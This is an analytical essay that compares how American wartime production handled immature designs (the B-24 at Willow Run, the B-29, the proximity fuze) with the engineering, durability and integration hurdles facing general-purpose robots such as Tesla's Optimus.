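An AI planner for robot production would have more trouble getting accurate data than the War Production Board did. During the war, an agency that needed 100 tons of steel and expected a 15 percent cut had a reason to ask for 118. An AI planner could spot some exaggeration by comparing similar factories, but it would need to see each company's inventory to be certain. The Board could legally require companies to report their inventories, whereas a robot maker would have little reason to show its own to a planner that also served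 its competitors.

The feasibility dispute is a useful test of what better calculations can achieve. The Board's economists had a roughly correct answer by March 1942, although industry eventually produced about 10 percent more than they thought possible. By the end of May, the Army had made about three-quarters of its eventual cuts, so good analysis seems to have persuaded people fairly quickly. The remaining cuts took until November, and the target rose in September. Better forecasts might have shortened that argument, but they could not have settled whether landing craft mattered more than escort ships, because that depended on what the country's leaders wanted to do first.

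Robot makers would need less government direction than the wartime services did because they could rely on prices. The wartime government controlled prices, so buyers could not simply outbid one another for steel. If a shortage added $1,000 to the price of every reducer, a humanoid with 22 of them would cost $22,000 more. A robot that did $240,000 of work a year, as in Forethought's example, would earn that back in about five weeks. Its maker could therefore outbid most other users of reducers without a government order, but robot makers could not afford to do so until their robots were that useful.

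A company that makes its own parts needs outside authority even less. Its managers can let an AI system decide which line gets the next batch of gears, and employees have to comply. Long-term contracts extend some of that control to suppliers. Governments could go further by giving AI-run companies special economic zones with few restrictions, but those companies would still have to import whatever the zone did not produce.

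China requires a license to export dysprosium, and buyers cannot avoid that requirement by paying more or planning better. AI might design motors that need less dysprosium, or help open mines and refineries elsewhere. But engineers would have to test the motors under load, and the mines and refineries would take time to build.

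## How far wartime production relied on proven designs

All the planes the US Army Air Forces flew in the Second World War were in production or under development before the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, a chapter of the official air history, a plane rarely went from first idea to combat in less than three years, and often took five or more. But some planes were much further along than others. In December 1941 the B-17 bomber had been flying for more than six years, while the B-29 was still nine months from its first flight.

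### How old the designs were

Some munitions, such as high-explosive artillery shells, were old. Factories had made these shells by the million in the First World War and mainly had to do it again on a larger scale. The table gives dates for six products that were more complicated than shells. Most of the aircraft dates come from *The Production Record*.

| Product | Design began | First flight, prototype or launch | Production began | Peak year |
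| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-17 bomber | August 1934 | July 1935 | 1939 | 1944 |
| B-24 bomber | September 1938 | December 1939 | June 1941 | 1944 |
| P-51 fighter | May 1940 | 1940 | August 1941 | 1944 |
| Sherman tank | August 1940 | September 1941 | February 1942 | 1943 |
| Liberty cargo ship | Early 1941, from a British design | September 1941 | April 1941 | 1943 |
| B-29 bomber | June 1940 | September 1942 | July 1943 | 1945 |

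The B-17 was the best-proven plane on the list, mostly because the Army had been slow to buy it. After the first one crashed in 1935, the Air Corps cut a planned order from 65 planes to 13. In a 1936 study, the War Department argued that no country could attack the United States by air, so the Army did not need expensive long-range bombers. Those 13 planes were still the only long-range bombers the Army had in the autumn of 1938. The B-24 was less thoroughly tested. Its maker, Consolidated, drew on experience with the B-17, but the Air Corps ordered 43 more B-24s before the first one flew.

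The Liberty ship and the Sherman tank were based largely on existing designs. The ship was an adapted British cargo steamer with an old-fashioned steam engine, so American yards could start without a prototype. The Sherman used much of the chassis of the M3 tank, which American factories were already making. Even so, the Liberty ship had a serious new fault. Builders welded the hulls, which was much faster than riveting them, but some hulls cracked in cold water, and a few ships broke in two.

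Production could scale without a proven design, as it did for the P-51. The Army accepted the 500th P-51 two years after design began, the shortest time among the 12 combat planes for which *The Production Record* gives dates. Newer planes generally reached that point faster. Planes begun before 1939, excluding the B-17, averaged about four and a quarter years from the start of design to the 500th plane, while those begun later averaged about three.

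The same dates show that the B-24 and B-29 factory systems each took 12 months to get from their first production plane to their 500th, although the B-29 was far less proven and weighed about twice as much as a B-17. The P-47 fighter, designed in 1940, also took 12 months, and the P-51 took nine. The comparison favors the B-29, because the country had many more tools and trained workers by 1943 than in 1941. Still, an immature design evidently did not stop a factory from building large numbers of planes. The acceptance figures don't show whether those planes were fit to use when they left the factory.

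### Why the Army could not freeze its planes

A design freeze is a decision to stop changing a product so that manufacturers can make tools and parts for one version. A mechanic who builds planes one at a time can move a bracket by drilling new holes. On an assembly line, a beginner drills through guides in a jig, a frame that holds the part in the right place, so moving the bracket means altering the jig. If the bracket now blocks a pipe, the pipe's supplier has to alter its tools too, and the parts already in stock may be scrap. Carmakers limited these disruptions by keeping each model's design fixed for at least a year.

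Aircraft makers asked the government for the same thing in 1940, but the Army's crews were soon fighting in too many different places. Planes needed protection from sand in the desert and from cold in the Arctic. The Army wanted some B-24s to hunt submarines and others to take photographs. Crews everywhere asked for more armor, guns and fuel, and the equipment for finding targets changed especially fast.

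Officials had more success standardizing the parts inside the planes. From September 1940 a joint committee looked for parts that the Army, the Navy and the British could share. Navy planes had to land on carriers, so they could not be the same as Army planes, but both could use the same bolts, pumps, radios and engines. Britain helped by buying only types that the American services also used.

For the planes themselves, the Army compromised by having factories build a standard version and workers elsewhere alter it. In the summer and fall of 1941, an American general visiting Britain found that the British were making so many changes to newly arrived American planes that their repair depots were overloaded. The Army proposed ten modification centers in the United States to make such changes before the planes left. It wanted the aircraft companies to run the centers, but they were too busy,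 so it turned to airlines, which already had maintenance shops.

The first center opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in late January 1942. Twelve were operating by July, and eventually there were 28, though never all at once. At their peak, the centers had 5 million square feet of floor space and more than 45,000 workers. Altering one plane took from a dozen man-hours to many hundreds, and heavy bombers took the most.

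These 45,000 people were only part of the workforce. At the end of 1943, the Army's own repair shops still spent 40 to 50 percent of their effort on modifications. In 1944 two large depots in the European theater, with about 28,000 men between them, devoted most of their resources to modifications. Changes also made it harder to predict which spare parts the air force would need. In August 1943 the Army was willing to give up as many as 200 new B-24s to get spares for those already in service.

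According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, manufacturers often froze designs to speed up production, and many planes left the factory with flaws that had to be fixed before use. *The Production Record* concludes that before 1944 the Army could not have reduced this later work substantially without unacceptable delays. The Army's attempts to do better support that conclusion, though it comes from an official history that might be expected to defend the air force's choice. In 1943 the Army tried to limit itself to two standard sets of changes, one for Europe and one for the war against Japan. The plan did not work well because requirements kept varying within each region. The Army did not risk slowing the assembly lines to make more of the changes there until the summer of 1944, when it was clear that output would be sufficient.

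British manufacturers relied less on mass production. According to *British Military Aircraft Production 1935-1941*, attempts to speed up technical progress complicated their expansion before 1938. The industry later grew quickly while remaining flexible enough to change what it made. The United States built more planes with its more rigid system but also had a much larger economy, so the totals do not show which method was better.

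### Ford and the B-24 at Willow Run

The B-24 was already a working bomber when Ford finished its first complete one at Willow Run in September 1942. The Army had accepted 500 of them by that June. Even with a proven design, Ford did not find the plane easy to build.

In May 1940 Henry Ford announced that the company could build "1,000 airplanes a day", as Time magazine recalled that fall. The first plan for Willow Run was much more modest. Ford would make parts for 100 B-24s a month, and Consolidated and Douglas would assemble them in Texas and Oklahoma. In the spring of 1941, before much of the plant existed, officials enlarged it by about 200 percent and raised the goal to 150 sets of parts and 200 complete planes a month.

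SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2 And How Many Did It Manufacture?* reports that Ford's Willow Run plant completed only 56 bombers in 1942 and 37 in January 1943. Critics called the plant "Will it Run". Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and February 1943. Ford's managers told him that the government kept changing the design. According to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, Truman was unimpressed and wanted finished bombers.

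The managers had a point, because Ford's methods depended more on a fixed design than the aircraft companies' methods did. Aircraft makers usually shaped aluminum parts with soft metal dies, but Ford used hard steel ones. Steel dies lasted longer and made more accurate parts, which suited a carmaker that expected to make the same part thousands of times, but they were a poor match for a plane whose design kept changing.

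Other factories were building the same bomber as Ford and receiving many of the same changes, so design changes cannot explain why Ford was so late. Adapting car methods to airframes was probably a bigger problem. For example, Consolidated's drawings were incomplete because its experienced workers could fill in the gaps. Ford's new employees could not, so its engineers had to redraw the plane. Ford's plant was also in open country, where thousands of new workers had trouble finding housing.

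Douglas and Vega, which built the B-17 under license from Boeing, were already experienced aircraft makers, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* calls the three companies one of the most effective production teams of the war. A design could apparently be proven for one kind of factory but not for another. Consolidated had shown that the B-24 could fly and fight and that skilled aircraft workers could build it, but nobody had shown that beginners could build it with a carmaker's tools.

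Ford eventually succeeded, and its rigid tools were a great advantage once they worked. In April 1944 Willow Run turned out 453 planes in 468 working hours, or about one an hour. Over that whole year it produced 92.6 million pounds of airframes, more than any other American plant and over half as much as all of Germany.

That success came roughly three years after construction began, a few months longer than new assembly plants usually took, and just after national aircraft output had peaked. In September 1944 Ford was planning to increase production to 650 planes a month when the government cut its orders, because the war against Japan needed the longer-range B-29. Willow Run finished its last B-24 on June 28, 1945, having built 6,792 complete planes and 1,893 sets of parts.

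### The B-29 and the Battle of Kansas

The B-29 was the opposite case, a new design built largely by experienced aircraft companies. The Air Corps normally tested a plane thoroughly before ordering it in quantity, but its head, General Henry Arnold, estimated that doing so would delay the B-29 until at least 1945. On May 17, 1941, the Air Corps therefore authorized Boeing to start manufacturing with only blueprints and a wooden mock-up to go by. The first B-29 flew 16 months later, on September 21, 1942, when more than 1,600 were already on order. *The VLR Project*, the official account of the plane's origins, says people called this "the three-billion-dollar gamble".

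The B-29 had a pressurized cabin and remote-controlled gun turrets, both difficult to engineer, but its engine caused the worst trouble. The Wright R-3350 had first run in 1937, but its maker had neglected it in favor of engines that were already selling. *The B-29’s Battle of Kansas* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) lists the resulting faults: poor cooling, too little oil reaching the upper cylinders, weak gears, and fuel that mixed badly with air. The engine overheated and sometimes caught fire, and its many magnesium parts made the fires worse.

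On February 18, 1943, the second B-29 prototype caught fire and crashed into a factory. The accident killed Boeing's chief test pilot, ten of its engineers and about twenty people on the ground, and it delayed the program by several months. Production began in July while engineers were still correcting the prototypes, so each correction had to reach all the factories, in several states, that were already making parts.

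President Roosevelt had promised China that B-29s would be bombing Japan from Chinese bases by the spring of 1944. *The Twentieth Air Force*, another chapter of the official history, reports that in late November 1943 the Army had one B-29 for every 12 crews in training. The crews practiced mostly in older bombers. Fewer than 100 B-29s existed at about that time, and only around 15 percent could fly.

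Arnold visited the Wichita factory in January 1944 and returned on March 9 to find no planes ready for combat. In a memo quoted in Kirtland Air Force Base's *A case study in modernization*, he called the situation "a disgrace to the Army Air Forces". The Army gave the B-29 priority over all its other aircraft programs and sent its best mechanics to Kansas, and Boeing sent 600 workers. The modification centers had too little hangar space, so people worked outdoors in temperatures between about -2 and 20 degrees Fahrenheit, sometimes for only 20 minutes before they had to warm up. They replaced whole rudders, strengthened the fuselage with steel plates and resoldered thousands of electrical connections. By April 15 they had 150 planes ready.

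This "Battle of Kansas" took only about five weeks, but the new engines still overheated afterward. According to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, engine trouble brought down more B-29s than the Japanese did. In the first raid on Japan, in June 1944, the Army lost one plane to antiaircraft fire and seven in accidents. The B-29 also continued to take up modification capacity. A center in Birmingham, Alabama, with 8,000 to 9,000 workers, spent most of its effort on the plane.

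The B-29 program cost about $3 billion, compared with $2 billion for the atomic bomb. Most of that money would have gone to planes and factories even with a mature design, so the total is a poor measure of how much haste added to the cost. One B-29 airframe used as much material by weight as 11 P-51s, so a failure would have wasted capacity that other programs badly needed.

In return, the Army got the B-29 into combat in June 1944, at least half a year before Arnold thought normal procedures could have delivered it. The early raids from China did little damage to Japan, but later raids from the Mariana Islands did a great deal, with planes and crews that had benefited from the earlier trouble. By the end of August 1945 the Army had accepted more than 3,700 B-29s, and factory labor per plane had fallen from over 150,000 hours to about 20,000.

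### The proximity fuze

American companies had built bombers before the B-29, but nobody had mass-produced anything like the proximity fuze, a small radio set in the nose of a shell that detected a nearby target and set off the explosive. Older antiaircraft shells exploded after a time that the gun crew set before firing, so they usually burst too early or too late.

American work on the proximity fuze began in 1940, with help from British research. Its glass radio tubes had to withstand about 20,000 times the force of gravity when the gun fired. In a trial in January 1942, roughly half the fuzes worked, and the Navy ordered production. An American ship first shot down a plane with one in January 1943. By the end of the war, factories had made about 22 million, and the cost of each had fallen from more than $700 to less than $20.

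The proximity fuze is strong evidence against the claim that wartime mass production needed proven designs. It went from research to combat in under three years, and engineers were still making important changes after production started. For example, the first batteries went flat in storage, so later fuzes used a battery that became active only when the gun fired. Synthetic rubber also grew from very little to a large industry during the war.

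The fuze had advantages that a bomber lacked, though. Engineers could fire hundreds of fuzes, see how many failed, and try a new version soon afterward. When a fuze failed in combat, the crew lost one shell and fired another, so even a fuze that worked half the time was worth having, while a bomber with an engine that unreliable would have been useless. The fuze was also the only new part of the weapon, since it fitted existing shells and guns, and its makers could draw on a radio industry that already produced small tubes for hearing aids.

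### Faults that could wait

New designs were riskier than the successful planes suggest. Boeing's B-29 had a rival, Consolidated's B-32, which the Army funded in case the B-29 failed. The Army ordered prototypes of both on the same day in September 1940, and both first flew in September 1942. Tests of the B-32 revealed aerodynamic problems, and Consolidated had to redesign the tail. The Army ordered almost 2,000 B-32s but had received only 118 by the end of August 1945, of which fifteen saw combat. The government could survive the failure of one very large bomber program because it could afford two. A company or country that had relied only on the B-32 would have had almost nothing.

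The B-26, a smaller bomber that the Air Corps bought "right off the drawing board" in 1939, also nearly failed. After a series of accidents, some fatal, the Army suspended production in early 1942 while the manufacturer made changes, most importantly a larger wing. Production resumed in May, but the Army twice considered scrapping the plane later that year. The B-26 went on to perform well, and the Army eventually accepted more than 5,000. Modification centers could not have fixed it by adding equipment to finished planes, because it needed a larger wing.

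The B-17 changed at least as much, but the changes were easier to manage. Between 1939 and 1945 its fuel capacity more than doubled, the number of machine guns rose from five to 12, and it gained armor and powered turrets. Workers could add much of this to a plane whose wings, engines and controls already worked, either at a modification center or when the factory was ready to introduce a new version.

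Sometimes the Army accepted a basic fault in a design. By 1942 it believed the B-24 would be more stable with a single tail than with twin tails. Consolidated flew test versions in 1943, and in April 1944 the Army decided all future B-24s should have the new tail. Most of the planes with the new tail went to the Navy, and the Army flew twin-tailed B-24s until the end of the war. The old tail was good enough to use, and changing it earlier would have disrupted several factories at once.

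Wartime factories therefore still had to make changes when they built a mature design, but its remaining faults were much more likely to be ones that crews could tolerate for a while or that workers could fix after the line was running. Robot makers can fix a faulty control program on every finished robot within hours, but to fix a faulty gear or hand, they will have to replace the part in each robot and perhaps rebuild the line that makes the part.

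## Why general-purpose robots are harder to design and put to work

An artillery shell has to work only once. A B-17 had to fly many times, but it had a trained crew, and mechanics serviced it between missions. A general-purpose robot has no crew, so it has to come with a control program that can recognize what is in front of it, choose what to do and notice when something has gone wrong. Its body has to do varied work for thousands of hours with little attention, because a robot that constantly needs help saves hardly any labor.

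A car that covers 150,000 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour runs for 5,000 hours in its life. A robot working 20 hours a day would reach that total in a little over eight months. Factory arms last far longer than 5,000 hours, but they are heavy, bolted to the floor and powered through a cable.

### Tesla's unfinished hand

Tesla has struggled with the hand of its Optimus robot for more than a year. The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors* describes an early redesign with 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. Tesla moved the motor units that drive the hand's joints into the forearm and covered the fingers and palm with a soft protective layer.

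According to supply-chain rumors in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Optimus boast in doubt as humanoid robot production plans halted*, Tesla had assembled about 1,000 robots by June 2025, when it stopped buying parts so that engineers could rework the design again. The rumored problems were overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and battery limits. DragonSlayer101's *Tesla temporarily halts mass production of Optimus robots citing design challenges* relays a report that Tesla paused production because engineers were struggling to make the hands dexterous enough. Musk has also acknowledged that a recently patented hand design failed, according to Teslarati.

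Tangermann (2026) reports in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* that by September 2026 Tesla was developing a "sensing glove" that workers could swap quickly, instead of building touch sensors into the hand. That looks like a sensible concession, since the surface that touches everything will probably wear out first and a glove should be cheaper to replace than a hand. Musk described the underlying conflict on an investor call in October. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and they cannot heal as human skin does.

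Most of Optimus's other mechanical and electrical design has settled, according to 易. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla has already installed most of its production line at Fremont, although parts of the design are still changing. Tesla is building the factory before it has finished the product, as the Army did with the B-29. Lambert wrote in September that the robots now coming off the line are not the version Tesla plans to sell, which has to meet stricter durability requirements.

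Tesla's schedule has slipped repeatedly. In 2024 Musk promised at least a thousand robots in Tesla's factories by 2025, and in January 2025 he predicted roughly 10,000 by the end of that year, many of them doing useful things. A year later he warned of an "agonizingly slow" start, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*. Given that record, the end of 2027 seems optimistic for the first deliveries to customers. Lambert thinks XPeng and Boston Dynamics, which are at least as far along, face the same trouble with hands, durability and AI, though Tesla may still be a poor guide to the industry.

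### How long a robot can work between repairs

Musk has given only a rough idea of how durable Optimus is. He said one problem Tesla still has to solve is making sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. A month of nonstop work is 720 hours.

Complex hands make durability harder to achieve because they have so many parts. Denain and Rivière put the number of actuators in a Tesla hand at roughly 50, so a robot has about 100 in its two hands. Suppose each one fails at random, on average once in 10,000 hours. One of the 100 will then fail about every 100 hours, or every five days if the robot works 20 hours a day. A robot with two simple grippers, each with one actuator, would go 5,000 hours between such failures. To match that, the actuators in the complex hands would have to last 500,000 hours on average. Not every failure would stop work, since a robot with one stiff finger can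 still carry boxes, but somebody would eventually have to repair the finger.

Short-lived hands would also slow the growth of the robot population. A million new robots need two million hands. If hands lasted a month, those robots would need 24 million hands a year to keep working, and each replacement would use gears that could have gone into new robots.

Whether owners would put up with this depends on how much work the robot does. If a new pair of hands costs $5,000, including fitting, replacing them every month costs $60,000 a year. A robot that did $240,000 of work a year, as in Forethought's example, could easily cover that, but one that did the work of a single $40,000 employee could not. Fragile hands are therefore a bigger problem for the mediocre robots companies will build first than for the excellent ones they hope to build later.

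Batteries matter less, because a robot that works for two hours and then charges for one still works 16 hours a day, and robots that stay in one place can run from a cable. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* reports that Kepler's K2 humanoid can operate continuously for eight hours and is priced at about $34,000.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Some robot companies hope to make robot hands dexterous by training control programs on enormous amounts of video. Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that this will fail because video leaves out touch. Brooks has been building humanoids since 1992, but he also has a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial interest in an alternative to humanoids.

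A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand.

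Brooks argues that machine learning worked so well for speech, images and text because engineers prepared the data in a way that preserved what people need in order to understand it. Before training a speech system, for example, they usually cut the sound into short frames and separate its frequencies, using methods that grew out of telephone research on what a listener has to hear. Nobody has comparable methods for recording touch, storing it and playing it back. A company that collects only video may therefore be missing the most important information, however much video it collects.

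Brooks also doubts that companies are teaching robots the right thing. The usual goal is a policy, a rule that turns current sensor readings directly into the next movement. People seem to follow a plan, such as opening a matchbox, picking up a match and turning it around, and use touch to adjust each step. Brooks thinks a dexterous robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

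The argument about data preparation is the weaker part of Brooks's case. Newer image-recognition systems work well without much of the structure that engineers once built into them, so past successes may have depended on it less than he believes. Touch sensors are also improving. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a Sharpa hand with over 1,000 sensors in each fingertip, which can detect a force of 0.005 newtons, about the weight of half a gram. The sensor count matches the number of receptors in a human fingertip, though human receptors come in several types and feed a nervous system with years of practice. Sharpa acknowledges that robust, general-purpose dexterity is still a problem.

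Brooks makes a stronger case about the shortage of touch data. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes, but there is no such archive of touch. Researchers in Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT are starting to collect touch data. A person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about ten centimeters from their own. When they move their fingers, the robot's fingers move too, and sensors in the robot hand record what it touches.

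Tesla can learn from a large fleet of cars but has no comparable fleet of robots at work, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots generate their own data by practicing tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Ten thousand robots practicing for 20 hours a day would produce 200,000 hours of experience daily. That could overcome the data shortage, but only if their hands have good enough touch sensing to make the recordings useful. If Tesla changes the sensors later, it may have to collect some of the data again.

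### Weak bodies or weak brains

Timothy B. Lee estimates that going from a working humanoid prototype to mass use would take 10 to 20 years, largely because of cost and durability. In Cotra and Lee, he imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wore out would not be worth buying, even if it were cheap to make.

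Lee's favorite example is Starship, whose sidewalk robots are wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. Lee visited them at a university about six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown much larger, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs, human helpers and thin profit margins held them back.

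Ajeya Cotra attributes the limits of current robots more to their control software than to their hardware. If Cotra is right, a good control program would arrive when the world already had tens of thousands of robots that could use it and was making more each year. The 10 to 20 years would then overlap with AI development instead of starting after it.

One way to tell whether a robot's body or its control program is at fault is to have a skilled person operate it. If the operator can do the job through the robot, the body is good enough and the program is the problem. Binder points out that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also used remote-controlled machines to build structures underwater and perform surgery. People who have lost a hand use a split hook to farm and weld, though it has only two rigid fingers worked by a cable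 and no sense of touch.

These examples support Cotra, with some qualifications. Surgical robots and undersea machines are expensive and do a narrow range of work. A person with a hook still feels the pull of the cable and the load on the arm, but many robots can't. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that people operating robots to create training examples get no force feedback at the wrist, struggle to do much more with the fingers than open and close them, and seem to achieve a precision of only one to three centimeters. These operators have excellent brains, so the limits must come from the robot's body or the equipment that connects them to it.

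Better software has nevertheless produced surprisingly good results with simple hardware. Denain and Rivière report that Physical Intelligence, which develops AI to control robots, has performed high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. Binder says today's systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and grippers. Even Johansson's experiment can support this view, because the woman with numb fingertips did light the match. A robot working at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day would do five hours of human work, which could be worthwhile if the robot were cheap.

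For jobs like moving boxes or loading machines, Cotra is probably right that control is the main obstacle. For assembling small parts by feel, Brooks has a strong case that the robot's body is also an obstacle. Lee's point about repair applies to both kinds of work, and better control software can only partly address it, for example by making the robot move more gently. Lee concedes that improvements in some areas can make up for weaknesses in others. For example, cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Lee would take a rapid increase in the number of humanoids as evidence of being wrong.

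### Fitting robots into workplaces

A robot that can do a task still needs integration, the work of fitting it into a workplace. Somebody has to train it for the job, adapt the tools, get safety approval, supervise it and repair it.

Most Optimus robots in Tesla's own factories are used for testing and data collection. Those that do factory work stay in tightly controlled, supervised areas and run programs for specific tasks. Tangermann reports that the robots can take days to learn a basic task, despite hundreds of thousands of hours of training data.

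Other humanoids have done more outside their makers' factories. According to New Market Pitch's tracker, robots from the American company Figure operated for more than 1,250 hours at BMW and contributed to 30,000 cars. That is one car every two and a half minutes, so the robots evidently kept up a regular task on a production line. But 1,250 hours is only about seven and a half months of full-time work for one person, and the totals don't show how often people had to step in or whether a person would have been faster. Agility's robot Digit has several large paying customers, including Toyota, which is a better sign than demonstrations, though a company may rent a few robots mainly to learn about them.

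Slow training is less of a problem when robots can share skills. Suppose a new task takes five days of practice. A factory with 1,000 robots doing the same job would need those five days only once. If the robots had 1,000 different jobs, the factory would need 5,000 robot-days of practice, which 100 robots could finish in 50 days. But a program trained for one job may fail when someone moves the parts bin or a supplier changes the packaging, and then the practice has to start again.

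The amount of supervision a robot needs depends on how often it fails. The table assumes that a robot does one task every 30 seconds for 20 hours a day, or 2,400 tasks a day, and that a person needs five minutes to fix each failure.

| Tasks done correctly | Failures per robot per day | Human time per robot per day | Robots per person on an eight-hour shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 percent | 24 | 2 hours | 4 |
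| 99.9 percent | 2.4 | 12 minutes | 40 |
| 99.99 percent | 0.24 | 1.2 minutes | 400 |

Even at 99 percent reliability, two hours of human attention yields 20 hours of robot work, as long as a failure means a dropped box rather than an injury or a stopped assembly line. A factory can therefore benefit from robots long before they are reliable enough to work unsupervised.

Legged robots are the hardest to make safe. When somebody walks too close to a factory arm, a safety system can cut the power and lock the joints. Cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall over, perhaps onto the person the shutdown was supposed to protect. Optimus weighs about 70 kilograms, so a fall that lowers its center of mass by 0.9 meters releases about 620 joules, roughly as much as a six-kilogram ball dropped from ten meters. A fall also leaves a heavy machine blocking the floor. As Musk told investors on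 Tesla's call, "you've got to carry it out like a body". A company can keep people out of the robots' area, but it then loses much of the advantage of a machine that fits into workplaces built for people.

Workplaces can also change to suit robots. Brooks describes how shippers and robot makers gradually adapted to each other. Robots could pick up soft packages most easily with suction cups, which is partly why such packages became more common in home delivery. Binder expects factories to mount tools directly on robot arms so that robots don't need fingers to grip them. Such changes make the robot's job much easier, but people have to make them one workplace at a time.

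### What Waymo's experience suggests

Driverless cars are further along than humanoids, so they give some idea of how long it takes a working machine to become common. Lee recalls that software from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, already handled 99 percent of cases correctly about ten years ago. Nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

Waymo's technology now basically works, but Lee still expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless (Cotra and Lee). Companies need time to build factories and get regulatory approval.

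Regulators also have to consider faults that a whole fleet shares. If a driverless car tried to drive around a roadblock, every other car with the same software might do it too, so a regulator would have good reason to stop them all. A human driver who did the same would give no reason to stop other drivers. Robots that share a control program would have the same weakness as the cars, because copying a skill to every robot in a day also copies its faults, so a single accident could halt an entire fleet even if the robots were safer than people on average.

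The delay for factory robots will probably be shorter than Waymo's. A factory owner can fence off an area, keep the lighting constant and accept a dropped part, whereas a taxi traveling at full speed has to cope with whatever is on a public road. Waymo's experience is a better guide to robots on construction sites, in hospitals and in homes.

Binder accepts that putting AI to work everywhere may take a few years, but calls this a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. That is reasonable if the question is whether robots will eventually transform the economy, but less so for forecasts based on the war, because the whole American munitions expansion took only about four years. A few years of integration could double the time between the first good robot and a large working fleet.

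### How much AI could shorten the work

AI should greatly speed up design. Engineering programs can test thousands of gear shapes, check whether the motor will overheat and train a simulated robot to walk, all much faster than physical trials could. Simulation works best where engineers understand the physics. Lee notes that this is why dancing is fairly easy for robots, while picking up an object without crushing it is hard. A robot can practice gripping a sponge in simulation a million times and still learn the wrong grip if the model of the sponge is poor.

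Physical tests are slower. Suppose engineers want a finger gear to last 2,000 hours and need four rounds of redesign to get there. Checking that a gear lasts that long takes 12 weeks of nonstop running. The table shows how many weeks each step takes in three cases.

| Step | Human designers | AI designs ten times faster | AI design, with prototypes and tests twice as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
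| Design and simulation | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Making tools and prototypes | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Endurance test | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| One round | 32 | 21.2 | 11.2 |
| Four rounds | 128 | 84.8 | 44.8 |

Designing ten times faster makes the whole process only one and a half times as fast. Speeding up the other steps as well makes it almost three times as fast. Engineers could shorten the endurance test by running the gear at double speed, but the gear would also get hotter. The heat might cause a failure that would never happen in normal use, or hide a fault that appears only when the grease is cold.

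The largest additional gain would come from needing fewer rounds. AI could propose ten promising designs and have a workshop build and test them all at once, which might reduce four rounds to two. The process would then take about 22 weeks instead of 128, nearly six times as fast. A company that expects to sell millions of robots could probably afford the extra prototypes.

Testing many robots at once finds rare failures quickly. To be 95 percent confident that a part fails less than once in 10,000 hours on average, engineers need about 30,000 hours of running without a failure. One robot working 20 hours a day would take about four years to accumulate those hours, while a thousand robots would take a day and a half.

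But none of those thousand robots would have run for more than 30 hours. If the gear always wore through at 1,500 hours, every robot would pass the test and then break down 75 working days later. Testing more robots wouldn't reveal the wear any sooner. Tesla's planned practice fleet would help with both problems, since 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would reveal rare faults within days and reach 2,000 hours each after 100 days. No wartime manufacturer could test that many copies of a bomber before it entered service.

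Some faults would still appear only at customers' sites, where robots encounter dust, cold, uneven floors and people who use them in ways their designers did not expect. AI could compare the records of every broken robot and identify a common cause within hours, while a human repair department might need months. The company would then have to make the replacement part and get someone to install it.

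Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years reflects the speed of human engineers and companies, so it looks too long for a world with very capable AI. If development became six times faster, a decade of redesign would take about 20 months. But the time needed for customers to gain confidence, regulators to approve legged robots and factories to grow would not shrink by the same factor.

### Wheels, arms and single-purpose machines

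Robot makers could avoid many of these problems by not building humanoids. A wheeled base doesn't fall over when the power goes off, and a fixed arm needs neither legs nor a battery. Grippers and suction cups already work in industry, while Brooks says nobody has managed to make jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. He expects plenty of humanoids in 15 years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models.

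Production of these simpler machines also starts from a much higher level. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, compared with 16,000 humanoids. To reach 10 million a year, production of arms would have to double a little over four times and production of humanoids more than nine times. Factories also made 33 million wheeled robots, but most were vacuum cleaners, so this figure is little evidence of the capacity to build wheeled machines with arms.

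Robot arm production has been doubling only about every eight years, even though the hardware works. If the main obstacle has been the cost of programming the arms, as Binder argues, capable AI could greatly increase demand. Alternatively, factories may have already bought arms for most of the jobs that suit them. AI control would widen the range of suitable jobs, but a fixed arm still could not do work that requires moving around, such as climbing a ladder.

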